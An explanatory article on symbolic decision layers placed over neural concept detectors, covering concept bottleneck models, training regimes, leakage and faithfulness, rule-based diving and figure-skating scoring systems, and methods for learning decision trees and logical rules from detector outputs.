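# Symbolic decision layers over neural detectors: accuracy, transparency and faithfulness

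## What is a symbolic layer over a neural network?

A symbolic decision layer is a readable procedure, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or a short scoring formula, that turns the outputs of a neural network into a decision. The network is a program whose internal numbers come from training on examples. It takes raw input, such as a photograph, an x-ray or a piece of text, and outputs values for things that people have names for, such as a bone spur or a yellow bill. Research on the best-known version, the concept bottleneck model, has grown quickly. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on it in *What's in the Bottle?*, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

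An end-to-end model is a network trained to go straight from input to decision. Given a photograph of a duck, it might output "duck" with a probability of 94%, but the millions of numbers between the pixels and the label have no names. In a hybrid system, the network outputs values for three attributes (white body, flat yellow bill and orange legs, an example from *LogicCBMs* by Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025), and a rule outputs "duck" if all three are present. Anyone who doubts the answer can check the three values and may find that the network gave "orange legs" a high value even though the bird's legs are under water.

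### Detector and symbolic layer

In the usual notation, a detector g maps the input x to a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x). A concept, sometimes called a symbol, is a named intermediate value that people can understand. The symbolic layer f maps the concept values to a decision, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole system is ŷ = f(g(x)). The hat marks a prediction. For example, c records whether the duck's legs are orange, and ĉ is the detector's prediction of c.

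*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to models of this form in which the decision depends on the input only through the concepts. The paper tested them on bird photographs and knee x-rays. The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species and has since become the standard test. The detector reduced each photograph to 112 yes-or-no attributes, and f chose the species from those. For the x-rays, f graded arthritis severity from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing.

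A concept bottleneck requires information to pass through the concepts, but it does not require f to be readable. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as f for the x-rays. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) call a prediction representation-interpretable if it derives only from units that people can understand, and a model functionally interpretable if the mapping to the decision is one that people can follow. A symbolic layer is meant to provide both kinds of interpretability.

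Four kinds of f recur in the literature:

- With hand-written rules, a specialist fixes the logic in advance and only the detector needs training.
- A decision tree is a branching series of tests on concept values, with a decision at the end of each branch. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, grew one that tells handwritten digits apart by the concepts "length", "thickness" and "width".
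- Learned logical rules are formulas such as "white body AND orange legs" that a training procedure finds in the data.
- A weighted sum gives each concept a weight for each possible decision, and the decision with the highest total wins. This is the usual choice in concept bottleneck models.

The weighted sum is easy to inspect, but it cannot express some simple rules. Vemuri and colleagues use the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on conditions. If white fur alone is enough to raise the total above the threshold, and so is brown fur alone, then both together raise it even further, so no choice of weights can express "one or the other but not both". Their model inserts learned logic gates between the concepts and the sum. For two concept values a and b, it replaces "exactly one of these" with a soft version, a + b − 2ab, which gradient-based training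 can use.

### Hard values, soft values and interventions

Suppose the detector outputs 0.9 for the white body, 0.8 for the bill and 0.7 for the legs. A system with soft values passes these numbers on unchanged, while one with hard values first converts each to yes or no, normally with a cut-off at 0.5, as in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). With hard values, all three conditions of the duck rule hold and the answer is "duck". A soft version that multiplies the three probabilities gives only 0.504. Soft values preserve the detector's uncertainty, but they can also allow leakage, which is information in a concept value beyond what the concept's true value would carry. Some systems instead pass on logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities.

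In an intervention, a user replaces a detected concept value by hand and the system recomputes its decision. Knab and colleagues give the example of a living room photograph that the system labels "bedroom" because the detector outputs 0.8 for "bed". A user who sees no bed sets the value to 0.0, and the answer changes to "living room" without retraining. Intervening is more awkward with logits because no fixed number means "true", so Koh and colleagues had to substitute a value near the top or bottom of the range the detector had produced in training.

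Such an edit changes a number inside the model and does not show cause and effect outside it. Koh and colleagues imagine a concept, "swelling", that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction of the arthritis grade, although causing swelling in a patient's knee would not give the patient arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

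Training requires examples in triples: the input x, its true concepts c and the correct decision y. Two penalties then guide the process. ConceptLoss grows as the detected concepts depart from the true ones, and TaskLoss grows as the decisions go wrong. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes, which later authors have kept:

- Independent training minimises ConceptLoss(g(x), c) over g and, separately, TaskLoss(f(c), y) over f. The layer f trains on true concepts only.
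- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then minimises TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y) over f.
- Joint training minimises TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · ConceptLoss(g(x), c) over f and g at once.

An independently trained f is trained only on clean inputs, but in use it receives the detector's imperfect outputs. Sequential training lets f adjust to the detector's errors. If the detector often misses orange legs, for example, f can put more weight on the bill. Joint training also adjusts the detector to improve the decision, so a concept value can drift from its annotated meaning if that helps the decision.

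The weight λ controls how strongly training penalizes that drift. At λ = 0 the concept penalty disappears, leaving an end-to-end model, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Koh and colleagues treat a very large λ as equivalent to sequential training. When they used a low setting, λ = 0.01, on the knee x-rays, replacing the detected concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, although such a correction should improve them. They attributed this to concept values that did not align well with the true concepts.

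Joint training also needs an f through which gradients can flow, and an ordinary decision tree, with its abrupt yes-or-no splits, does not qualify.

### Explanations added afterwards

Using a symbolic layer differs from explaining a finished end-to-end network, where the network still makes the decisions and a separate method explains them. A common kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows heat maps of one dog photograph for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network computed from them.

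Another method fits a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's decisions. Researchers call their rate of agreement fidelity. Rudin objects that a 90% match leaves one explanation in ten wrong, with no way of telling which. Even a perfect match would not show that the imitation works the way the network does, because it can reach the same outputs by other means. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so an imitation could reproduce the model's predictions quite well with a rule about race, even though the model never used race.

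A fitted decision tree can also replace the network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree partly on the predictions of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.21% accuracy. The tree reached 96.76%, against 94.45% for a tree trained on the correct labels alone. They used the tree itself to classify new digits, so its path was the computation behind each answer. The tree's structure was readable, but its splits were learned filters over pixels rather than named concepts, so a person had to look at each filter and guess what it picked out.

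Researchers can also search a trained network for concepts. Koh and colleagues did this with linear probes on an end-to-end bird classifier and got an average concept error of 0.09, compared with 0.03 for their bottleneck models. Another drawback is that changing a probe's output doesn't change the network's decision, because the decision doesn't depend on the probe.

### Trace faithfulness and concept faithfulness

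Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge mistakes the displayed reasons for the real ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws much the same distinction and warns that fluent, persuasive explanations can hide a model's failures.

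Faithfulness has two parts in a hybrid system, because the neural network computes concept values and the rules compute a decision from them. Trace faithfulness means that the displayed rule path is the computation that produced the decision from the concept values. Concept faithfulness means that a concept value tracks the thing it is named after. A system can have trace faithfulness without concept faithfulness. For example, the duck rule can run exactly as displayed while the value labelled "orange legs" responds to the colour of the water.

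Trace faithfulness holds by construction if f is the displayed rule and nothing bypasses the concepts, but either condition can fail. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on concepts and extracted logical formulas from it. The network still made the decisions, and the formulas approximated it very well on the CUB bird dataset (99.86% fidelity) but only moderately well on intensive-care records (79.11%).

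The bypass is the more serious failure. Many designers add a side channel, an extra path from input to decision, to recover information that the concepts miss. Debot and Marra describe the extreme case, in which one unnamed number contains the answer and a readable weighted sum copies it, ignoring every concept. To check for this, they propose replacing the side channel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the decision stays the same.

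A neural network can also bypass the symbolic layer in ways that are harder to spot. In the model from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), a neural network uses the raw input to select one rule from a learned rulebook, and the system then evaluates that rule exactly on the concepts. The printed rule does yield the decision, but the paper proves that three rules are enough for the selector to produce any answer. For a "yes", it selects a rule with no conditions. For a "no", it selects a rule that is false for that input, which is "every concept is present" when at least one is absent and "every concept is absent" when all are present. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the selector would then be making the decision itself, and they steer training towards rules that resemble typical concept patterns. A trace can therefore be exact from the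 chosen rule onwards and still leave out why the network chose that rule.

The architecture offers no such guarantee of concept faithfulness. An obvious first test is to measure how often the detector gets concepts right on new examples, but Koh and colleagues caution that a detector relying on a spurious correlation can score well if the test set is skewed. For example, they cleaned up noisy annotations in their bird data by giving every bird of a species the same attributes in the training data, so a detector that recognised the species by its bill could score well on leg colour without using the legs.

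Some early evidence suggests that detectors do behave this way. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed heat maps for individual concepts on CUB. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird under both joint and independent training, and the maps for "leg color" did not pick out the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues add that heat maps may be poorly suited to this purpose, and Rudin also objects to them, so the finding is better treated as a reason for further tests than as conclusive.

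The same split appears when the input is text. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a reasoning problem into a formal language, and a deterministic solver works out the answer. The solver's steps are faithful to the formal problem, but they are faithful to the original problem only if the translation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's general advice to verify claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" applies here. Researchers had made that claim about attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some words above others, before later work cast doubt on it.

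### Entropy and mutual information

Tests of concept values often rely on two quantities from information theory. One is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has 0 bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum is over all outcomes.

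Mutual information, written I, is how much the entropy of one variable drops when another is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the side correctly nine times in ten. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report provides about 0.53 bits of information. Tree-growing algorithms choose their splits with the same calculation. A group of five ducks and five geese has an entropy of 1 bit. If a test on the bill splits it into one group of four ducks and a goose and another of four geese and a duck, each has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the split gains 0.28 bits.

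Conditional mutual information measures how much a message adds to what the reader already knows. Someone tosses two fair coins and writes a note that truthfully gives the result of the first, using blue ink if the second came up heads and black ink if it came up tails. A reader who already knows the first result learns nothing from the words, but gets 1 bit of information from the ink, which fully determines the second result. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage in this way, as I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c). This is how much the detector's soft values ĉ reduce uncertainty about the decision y once the true concepts c are known.

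### The old dispute about accuracy

Systems that used named attributes to recognise faces, animals and other things existed well before 2020. End-to-end networks then overtook them in accuracy, and according to Koh and colleagues, this led to the common belief that readable models must lose accuracy. DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrated this belief with a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

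Rudin calls it a "myth" that interpretability must come at the expense of accuracy. The argument rests mainly on data whose columns are already meaningful, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences. Rudin reports that simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally on such data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results and repair the data brought larger gains. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

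Knab and colleagues (2026) still describe a persistent trade-off. They explain that if the concepts leave out information the decision needs, accuracy has to fall below that of an unconstrained network. Both positions can be right, since Rudin denies only that the loss is inevitable. A hybrid that starts from pixels has to construct the meaningful variables that Rudin's best cases had from the start. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on completeness, the degree to which the chosen concepts capture the input information that the decision needs.

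## How do hand-written rules score a dive?

Diving judges work from written criteria, so a designer can turn those criteria into rules without finding them in data. Each judge marks how well the diver performed a dive from 0 to 10, in half-point steps, and the marks are multiplied by a fixed degree of difficulty to give the competition total. Researchers call automating such judgements action quality assessment, and most train an end-to-end model to predict the judges' score from video. *A Decade of Action Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a deeper version, in which the system lists what the diver did well and badly, assesses how severe each mistake was and computes the score from that.

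Okamoto and Parmar (2024), in *Hierarchical NeuroSymbolic Approach for Comprehensive and Explainable Action Quality Assessment*, built a rule-based system for scoring platform dives. One of them, who has more than ten years' experience in the sport, supplied the rules, which follow the official USA Diving course for judges. Seven other experts checked them. The rules are short Python programs that do not use judges' scores.

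### From video to angles and distances

The system's three neural detectors process the video frame by frame. One outlines the platform, another the splash, and the third finds the diver and estimates where the joints are in the picture. In the paper's supplement, Okamoto and Parmar list the annotated images they needed: 854 for the platform, 998 for the splash, 920 for finding the diver and 5,570 for adapting an existing pose model to divers.

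The system calculates other values from these outputs, such as the angle at the hip or the distance between the diver and the platform. A diver looks bigger when the camera is closer, so the programs divide lengths by the distance from chest to pelvis, and the splash's area by the square of that distance.

This corrects for the camera's distance but not for its direction, because the system measures every angle in a flat image. If the camera films a diver exactly side-on, for example, the ankles can overlap in the picture while the feet are apart. The system's report gives angles to the nearest degree, but Okamoto and Parmar did not compare them with measurements made by hand.

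### Counting somersaults and finding the phases

The somersault counter follows an arrow from the diver's pelvis to the chest. For a diver who starts upright, the arrow points up, and the program works as follows:

1. Set the count of half somersaults to zero and the target direction to straight down.
2. In each frame after take-off, compute the angle between the arrow and the target.
3. If the angle is 75° or less, add one to the count and switch the target to the opposite direction.
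4. Continue to the last frame.

A dive with two and a half somersaults should end with a count of five. For a handstand start, the program swaps the two targets.

The 75° test is lenient, since the arrow has to turn only 105° of the full 180° to earn the first half somersault (the supplement gives 110°). Okamoto and Parmar chose this because judges also give credit for a half somersault if the diver completes most of it. However, one bad frame can add a whole somersault to the count. If the pose detector swaps chest and pelvis while the diver is still upright, the arrow points down, so the program adds a half somersault and switches the target to "up". When the detector recovers in the next frame, the arrow points up again and the program adds another half. The published pseudocode has no step that would catch this error.

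Twists need a different method, which tracks the length of an arrow from the diver's right hip to the left in the image. The arrow is longest when the diver is seen from the front or back, and shrinks to almost nothing from the side, where the hips overlap. Each time it grows and shrinks again, the diver has made half a twist. Other programs work out the direction of the dive from how the body rotates and the knees bend, and label the position "tuck" if the knee angle stays below 60° for much of the dive.

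The system then divides the dive into phases. Take-off ends once the hips have passed the platform's edge and the ankles are at least one and a half shin-lengths away from it. After that, a hip angle below 80° means the diver is somersaulting and a larger one means twisting, until the expected numbers of somersaults and twists are complete. Entry begins then, or when a splash appears or the diver disappears. Because the phases depend on the counts, a miscount can also make later programs measure the wrong frames.

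### Nine elements and their average

The last group of programs measures nine elements of quality:

| Element | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Distance from platform | Closest approach of any body part to the platform's edge |
| Height off platform | Highest point of any body part above the edge |
| Feet apart | Angle between the lower legs, averaged over the dive after take-off |
| Somersault tightness | Average hip angle while somersaulting |
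| Knee straightness | Average knee angle while somersaulting |
| Twist straightness | Average bend at the hips while twisting |
| Verticalness | Angle between the body and the vertical at entry |
| Body straightness at entry | Bend at the hips at entry |
| Splash | Area of the splash |

The system skips elements that don't apply, such as straight knees in a tuck dive. It turns each remaining measurement into a percentile among the platform dives in FineDiving, a dataset of competition videos. If a diver's feet were closer together than in 80% of those dives, the element scores 80%, which appears in the report as 8.0. The overall score is the plain average of the element scores.

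In the paper's first example, a dive scored 2.2 for feet apart, 2.7 for height, 4.1 for somersault tightness, 7.8 for knees, 5.5 for twist straightness, 6.3 for verticalness, 8.2 for body straightness at entry and 9.5 for splash. These eight scores average 5.8, but the reported overall score is 5.7. The ninth element, distance from the platform, is reported only as "Too Far". If its unreported score is about 5, all nine scores average 5.7.

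The same gap is larger in the second example, where the eight printed numbers average 4.9 but the reported score is 5.4. The distance is given as "Good", and its value would have to be about 9.7 to produce that score. The full reports also give distance only in words. So the rule does produce the score, but a diver can't recompute it from the report because the distance value is missing. This is a small display problem and would be easy to fix.

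Percentile scoring gives the average reference dive about 5 out of 10, even though the reference dives come from semifinals and finals at the Olympics and world championships. The report then attaches the labels of World Aquatics, the sport's governing body, in which 5 to 6.5 is "satisfactory" and 2.5 to 4.5 is "deficient". A typical dive from an Olympic final would therefore land near the border between the two. Okamoto and Parmar considered a fixed scale, but decided it would be somewhat arbitrary and require value judgements beyond the scope of their paper.

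Averaging also doesn't let one serious fault cap the score. Judge B, a certified judge they interviewed, described a national competition at which a diver came dangerously close to the platform. Judge B called the fault, which lowered the maximum mark from 10 to 2, and as a result the diver missed a place at the world championships. Judge B was "very excited" for the system to take over such calls, but a dive with 0 for distance and 10 for everything else would average 8.9. One more line of code would fix this, and an advantage of a hand-written layer is that anyone can see the problem and add the line.

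### Tests of recognition and timing

Okamoto and Parmar compared their system with neural models on two tasks with clear right answers. The first was identifying the dive in videos from the MTL-AQA dataset, where the neural model was C3D-MTL, a network Parmar had built earlier with Brendan Morris. The rules correctly identified the rotation type in 99.37% of dives, against 97.45% for C3D-MTL, and the number of twists in 93.27%, against 93.20%. They were also slightly more accurate on handstand starts, body position and somersault count.

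Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The usual MTL-AQA test set has 353 dives, according to *X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026), so a single dive changes accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, four times the difference on twists. All five of C3D-MTL's percentages match a whole number of correct dives out of 353, but none of the hybrid's do, so the two systems were probably not tested on exactly the same dives. The figures still support the conclusion that hand-written rules can recognise a dive about as well as a network trained to do so.

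The second task was to find where each phase of a dive begins and ends in the FineDiving dataset. The measure is the overlap between the predicted and annotated phases, divided by the total time they cover. The rules scored 93.92 against 82.51 for a neural model when an overlap of 0.5 was enough, and 77.17 against 34.31 when the threshold was 0.75. The rules' advantage makes sense because they can use the exact frame in which the hips pass the platform's edge. However, Okamoto and Parmar had trained their platform, diver and splash detectors on random frames from the same dataset.

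### What the experts agreed with

There was no such test for the score itself. Instead, Okamoto and Parmar showed 50 randomly chosen dives to each of six experts, who were trained judges, divers and coaches, and asked whether they agreed with the overall score and each element. Agreement was 92.5% for the overall score and ranged from 90.5% for verticalness to 100% for knee straightness. (The supplement describes the knee rule backwards, with 0° as the ideal, although a straight leg measures 180°. The perfect agreement suggests that the mistake is in the description and not in the code.)

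These numbers are high, but agreeing with a score on the screen is easier than arriving at it independently. The paper describes no control in which some scores were deliberately wrong, so it is hard to know how often the experts would have objected to an incorrect one.

In a second survey, experts preferred the hybrid system's output to C3D-MTL's 96.1% of the time. But the hybrid's output was a full report with pictures and nine assessments, while C3D-MTL's was only a score. The survey therefore can't show whether the experts liked having reasons or thought the hybrid's score was better. Showing them only the two scores would have been a cleaner test.

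Okamoto and Parmar found that when experts preferred the neural score, the cause was usually an error in the pose detector, which struggles with motion blur and with divers who are already half underwater. The difficulty with half-submerged divers affects the moment when the system measures verticalness, and may be why that element had the lowest agreement.

### Scoring without an agreed standard

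MTL-AQA includes seven judges' marks for each dive, but Okamoto and Parmar chose not to compare their scores with these marks because they consider the judges biased towards the entry. The accuracy gap in scoring is therefore unknown.

The paper gives good reasons for caution about judges' scores. Judges have about three seconds to settle on a mark. The USA Diving course warns that a good entry makes it easy to forgive earlier flaws. Coach A, an Olympic coach interviewed for the paper, said that a dive with an excellent start, height and tuck often gets only 3.5 or 4 if the diver straightens out too early and enters the water at an angle. Coach A also said that judges may give a well-known diver the benefit of the doubt. A network that copied these habits perfectly would get a perfect result on the standard test. High agreement among judges doesn't rule out bias, because they could all share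 the same one.

Two examples from the paper show the disagreement. C3D-MTL gave 9.7 to a dive with a loose flight and a very clean entry, while the hybrid gave it 5.7. Another dive was good in almost every respect but over-rotated and made a big splash. C3D-MTL gave it 3.4 and the hybrid gave it 6.4.

Comparing the scores with the judges' marks would have been useful even if the marks are biased. Fitting the marks to the nine elements would show how much weight judges give to the splash, and so measure the bias that the paper illustrates with three dives. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent in rejecting judges' marks as a standard and then relying on a panel that includes trained judges. It is a reasonable defence that the panel had more time and a breakdown of the dive, but the panel also saw the system's answer first.

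Okamoto and Parmar's system is meant to correct an emphasis on the entry, and they cite the USA Diving course, which holds that each phase should count equally. However, their average gives equal weight to each element, and three of the nine elements concern the entry. In a tuck dive without twists, only seven elements apply, so the entry makes up 43% of the score. If the dive also starts from a handstand, the system drops height as well, and the entry makes up half.

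Ding and colleagues offer another reading of the rules in their instructions for a language model that scores dives, which draw on the 2010 manual of FINA (now World Aquatics). The model is told to give one overall impression "without assigning equal phase weights", and to cap the mark at 4.5 if the diver's arms stay below the head in a head-first entry. The instructions also require pointed toes. None of the nine elements covers arms or toes, so the list is incomplete by that standard.

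The choice of weights can change who wins. With equal weights, the over-rotated dive beats the one with the loose flight, 6.4 to 5.7. If verticalness and splash together made up half of the score, the over-rotated dive would lose, about 4.6 to 6.5 (taking the hidden distance values as 10 and 5). Nothing in the videos shows which result is right. Okamoto and Parmar suggest that each judge could set and publish personal weights, which would at least make the disagreement public. A sport would probably still want one set of weights for everybody, which its governing body would have to choose.

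### Keeping the rubric but learning from judges

Figure skating allows a compromise between hand-written rules and a learned score. Its score sheets divide a performance into elements, such as jumps and spins, and list a base value for each element's difficulty and a grade of execution for its quality. A double axel has a base value of 3.3 points, for example, and a triple axel 8.0. The technical score is the sum of the base values and grades. A designer can keep this arithmetic as the readable layer and train a network to predict only the grades.

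In *IRIS*, Matsuyama, Kawaguchi and Lim (2023) scored figure skating using 150 videos of short programmes, in which skaters perform seven required elements. Their system divides each video into elements and predicts a grade for each element. It then totals these grades, the elements' known base values, and five scores for artistic and overall qualities. They trained it on the judges' score sheets. On 30 test videos, the rank correlation with the judges' totals was 0.829, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best earlier neural model had reached 0.615.

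Much of that gain came from the base values. When the system predicted each element's full score without dividing the video into elements, the correlation was 0.428. Supplying the base values raised it to 0.802. In *Rubric-Constrained Figure Skating Scoring*, Rai and Kovashka (2025) point out that these values came from score sheets completed after the performance, so they already reflected some of the skater's mistakes. On another dataset, Fis-V, adding up such values without using the video gave a correlation of 0.91 with the technical score.

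Rai and Kovashka used the official table of base values instead, which is available before the skater starts. Adding those up gave 0.76, which is still better than the earlier neural models managed from the video. Their full system reached 0.84. It represents each element of the performance as a list of numbers, o, and each line of the judging rubric, such as "fall during jump", as another list, r. The grade is

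grade = 6σ(Σ s · cos(o, r)) − 3,

where s is the number of points that the rubric line adds or deducts, cos measures how similar the two lists are, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The grade therefore lies between −3 and 3. The points come from the rubric, but training on the judges' technical scores determines which performances resemble which lines.

*RICA2* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2024) moves further towards a neural system. It arranges the steps of a dive in a graph that follows the rubric, but represents each step with a list of unnamed numbers instead of a score, and uses small networks to combine the numbers. This lets the system learn from final scores alone, but it no longer produces readable subscores.

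| System | Test | How it forms the score | Rank correlation with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and Parmar | Diving | Hand-written rules, equal weights | Not measured |
| Majeedi and colleagues | Diving, MTL-AQA | Learned, in the shape of the rubric | 0.959 |
| TPT | Diving, MTL-AQA | Purely neural | 0.961 |
| C3D-MTL | Diving, MTL-AQA | Purely neural | 0.904 |
| Matsuyama and colleagues | Skating, 30 videos | Base values plus learned grades | 0.829 |
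| Best earlier neural model | Skating, same dataset | Purely neural | 0.615 |
| Rai and Kovashka | Skating, Fis-V | Base values plus grades from rubric text | 0.84 |
| Dong and colleagues | Skating, Fis-V | Purely neural | 0.717 |

The MTL-AQA figures come from Ding and colleagues, and the last row comes from *Interpretable Long-term Action Quality Assessment* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Figures can't be compared between the two sports or between the two skating datasets, but within each dataset the best system with a rubric matches or beats the purely neural ones. In skating, this is partly because the rubric systems also receive the list of elements. When Rai and Kovashka gave the base values to an older neural model, its correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.77.

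These systems inherit whatever biases the judges have, which is what Okamoto and Parmar wanted to avoid. The entries on a familiar score sheet also may not mean what they appear to mean. Rai and Kovashka marked the start and end of 56 elements and checked where the network's attention peaked when it graded each one. In their full system, the peak fell on some element 58.9% of the time, but on the right one only 1.8% of the time, or once in 56. Attention is imperfect evidence of what a network used, but a skater who reads a low grade beside "triple axel" still has little reason to assume that it came from the axel.

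## How can trees and rules be learned from detector outputs?

Few tasks have a rulebook as detailed as diving's. Usually a designer has only examples, each pairing the detector's concept values with the correct decision, and needs an algorithm to learn rules from them. The simplest option is to grow a decision tree. Growing one doesn't require gradients, so a designer can add a tree to any finished detector.

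### Growing a tree

The algorithm puts all the training cases in one group and looks for the concept that best separates the decisions. It scores each concept by information gain, which is how far a split reduces entropy:

gain = H(S) − Σ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) · H(Sᵥ)

Here S is the group before the split, each Sᵥ is one of the groups after it, and |S| is the number of cases in S. Suppose half of 100 knee x-rays are positive for arthritis. The detector finds a bone spur in 60 x-rays, of which 45 are positive. It finds none in the other 40, of which 5 are positive. Entropy is 1 bit before the split. After it, entropy is 0.81 bits in the group with spurs and 0.54 bits in the group without. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.70 bits, so the gain is 0.30 bits.

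The algorithm splits on the concept with the highest gain and repeats the search inside each new group. It stops splitting a group when all its examples have the same decision or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Each final group, or leaf, outputs its most common decision.

With soft values, the algorithm also has to choose a threshold. It sorts the cases by the concept's value and calculates the gain for a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values. The best threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a tree can use information hidden in the soft values.

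This search chooses each split without considering later ones, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. A tree, unlike a weighted sum, can express "white fur or brown fur but not both" by testing one colour and then the other. But if all four combinations are equally common, testing either colour first leaves two groups that are each half positive. The gain is zero, so the algorithm may split on an irrelevant concept instead.

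Each path from the top of a finished tree to a leaf is a rule, with its tests joined by AND. *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) describes a system that converts every path into a rule and gives each rule a confidence, calculated from the training cases that reached the leaf. If the x-ray tree stopped after one split, "IF bone spur THEN arthritis" would have a confidence of 45 out of 60, or 75%.

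### A tree that chooses a robot's next step

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm a library of skills such as opening, moving and pouring, each with its own neural controller. A decision tree selects the next skill based on concept values from a camera image. The four test tasks were storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, serving cola and brewing coffee.

A language model proposed the concepts, and the researchers removed any that were ambiguous or not visible to the camera. They kept concepts such as "microwave door open" and "funnel above pot", ranging from 11 for the bread task to 21 for coffee. A second language model labelled training images with a yes or no for each concept. To save money, the researchers had it label only the first of every 50 frames and reused those labels for the other 49. A small detector then learned to output the concept values, so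 the robot doesn't need a language model while it works.

Wen and colleagues combined two of the training regimes described earlier. They first trained the detector jointly with a temporary linear layer that predicted the skill. They then discarded that layer, froze the detector and grew a tree of up to seven levels on its soft outputs. The tree also receives the concept values from the previous step, because a single image may not show whether the robot has already heated the bread.

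The measure was completion rate, the share of a task's steps that the system chooses correctly before its first mistake:

| Task | ConceptTree | Linear layer on the same concepts | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and snacks | 94.9% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Bread | 84.6% | 79.7% | 68.0% |
| Cola | 95.1% | 87.3% | 19.6% |
| Coffee | 37.1% | 18.2% | 5.5% |

The linear layer is the most useful comparison because it received the same concept values as the tree. The tree beat it on three of the four tasks, although the tree's coffee results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 17 points). The vision-language model is a less informative comparison because it worked from a description of the task, while the tree had learned from demonstrations. The figures therefore don't show how well a trained end-to-end network would have done. Each task also has a single expert sequence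 of skills, so a script that replayed the sequence without a camera would apparently score 100%.

The tree paths are short, averaging 3.2 tests for fruit and snacks and 5.8 for coffee, while the linear layer has between 96 and 152 non-zero weights. However, the whole coffee tree contains about 55 tests, so following one decision is much easier than checking the entire policy.

In one failure, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value of "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the value to 1.0 corrected the choice. To find which value to change, Wen and colleagues compare the path taken through the tree with the most similar path that ends in the right skill, and find the first test where the two differ. The method requires someone to know the right skill already.

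The example also shows that a test in the tree can differ from its plain-language reading. A score of 0.555 would have counted as "yes" with the usual cut-off of 0.5. In another failure, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29, so the tree would treat the door as open even if the detector's score meant it was more likely to be shut.

The temporary linear layer had a large effect on the coffee task. In a separate experiment with trees of up to ten levels, Wen and colleagues varied λ, here the weight on predicting the skill. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the coffee completion rate from 44.0% to 80.4%. The cola completion rate was highest, at 95.3%, with a weight of 0.05 and fell to 75.1% with a weight of 1. They suggest that the extra training helps when the stages of a task look alike but can distort the concepts. Completion rates aren't enough to determine whether the coffee concepts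 became more accurate or merely began to encode the stage of the task.

### Neurons that act as AND and OR

A tree-growing algorithm chooses one split at a time and never revises it. If the rules consist of artificial neurons, gradient-based training can adjust all of them together. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, built a two-layer network of this kind, called a decision rules network or DR-Net. Each neuron in the first layer represents one rule. It takes hard values x, each 0 or 1, and computes

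y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1.

The rule fires only if y is exactly 1. A positive weight means the concept must be present, a negative weight means it must be absent, and a zero weight removes it from the rule.

Suppose a neuron represents a duck rule with weights of 2 for a white body, 1 for orange legs and −3 for a red bill, plus a bias of −2. A white bird with orange legs and no red bill gives y = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the rule fires. If the same bird lacks orange legs, y is 0, and if it has a red bill as well as orange legs, y is −2, so the rule stays off in both cases. The neuron computes "white body AND orange legs AND NOT red bill". A second layer acts as OR and outputs "duck" if at least one of its rules fires.

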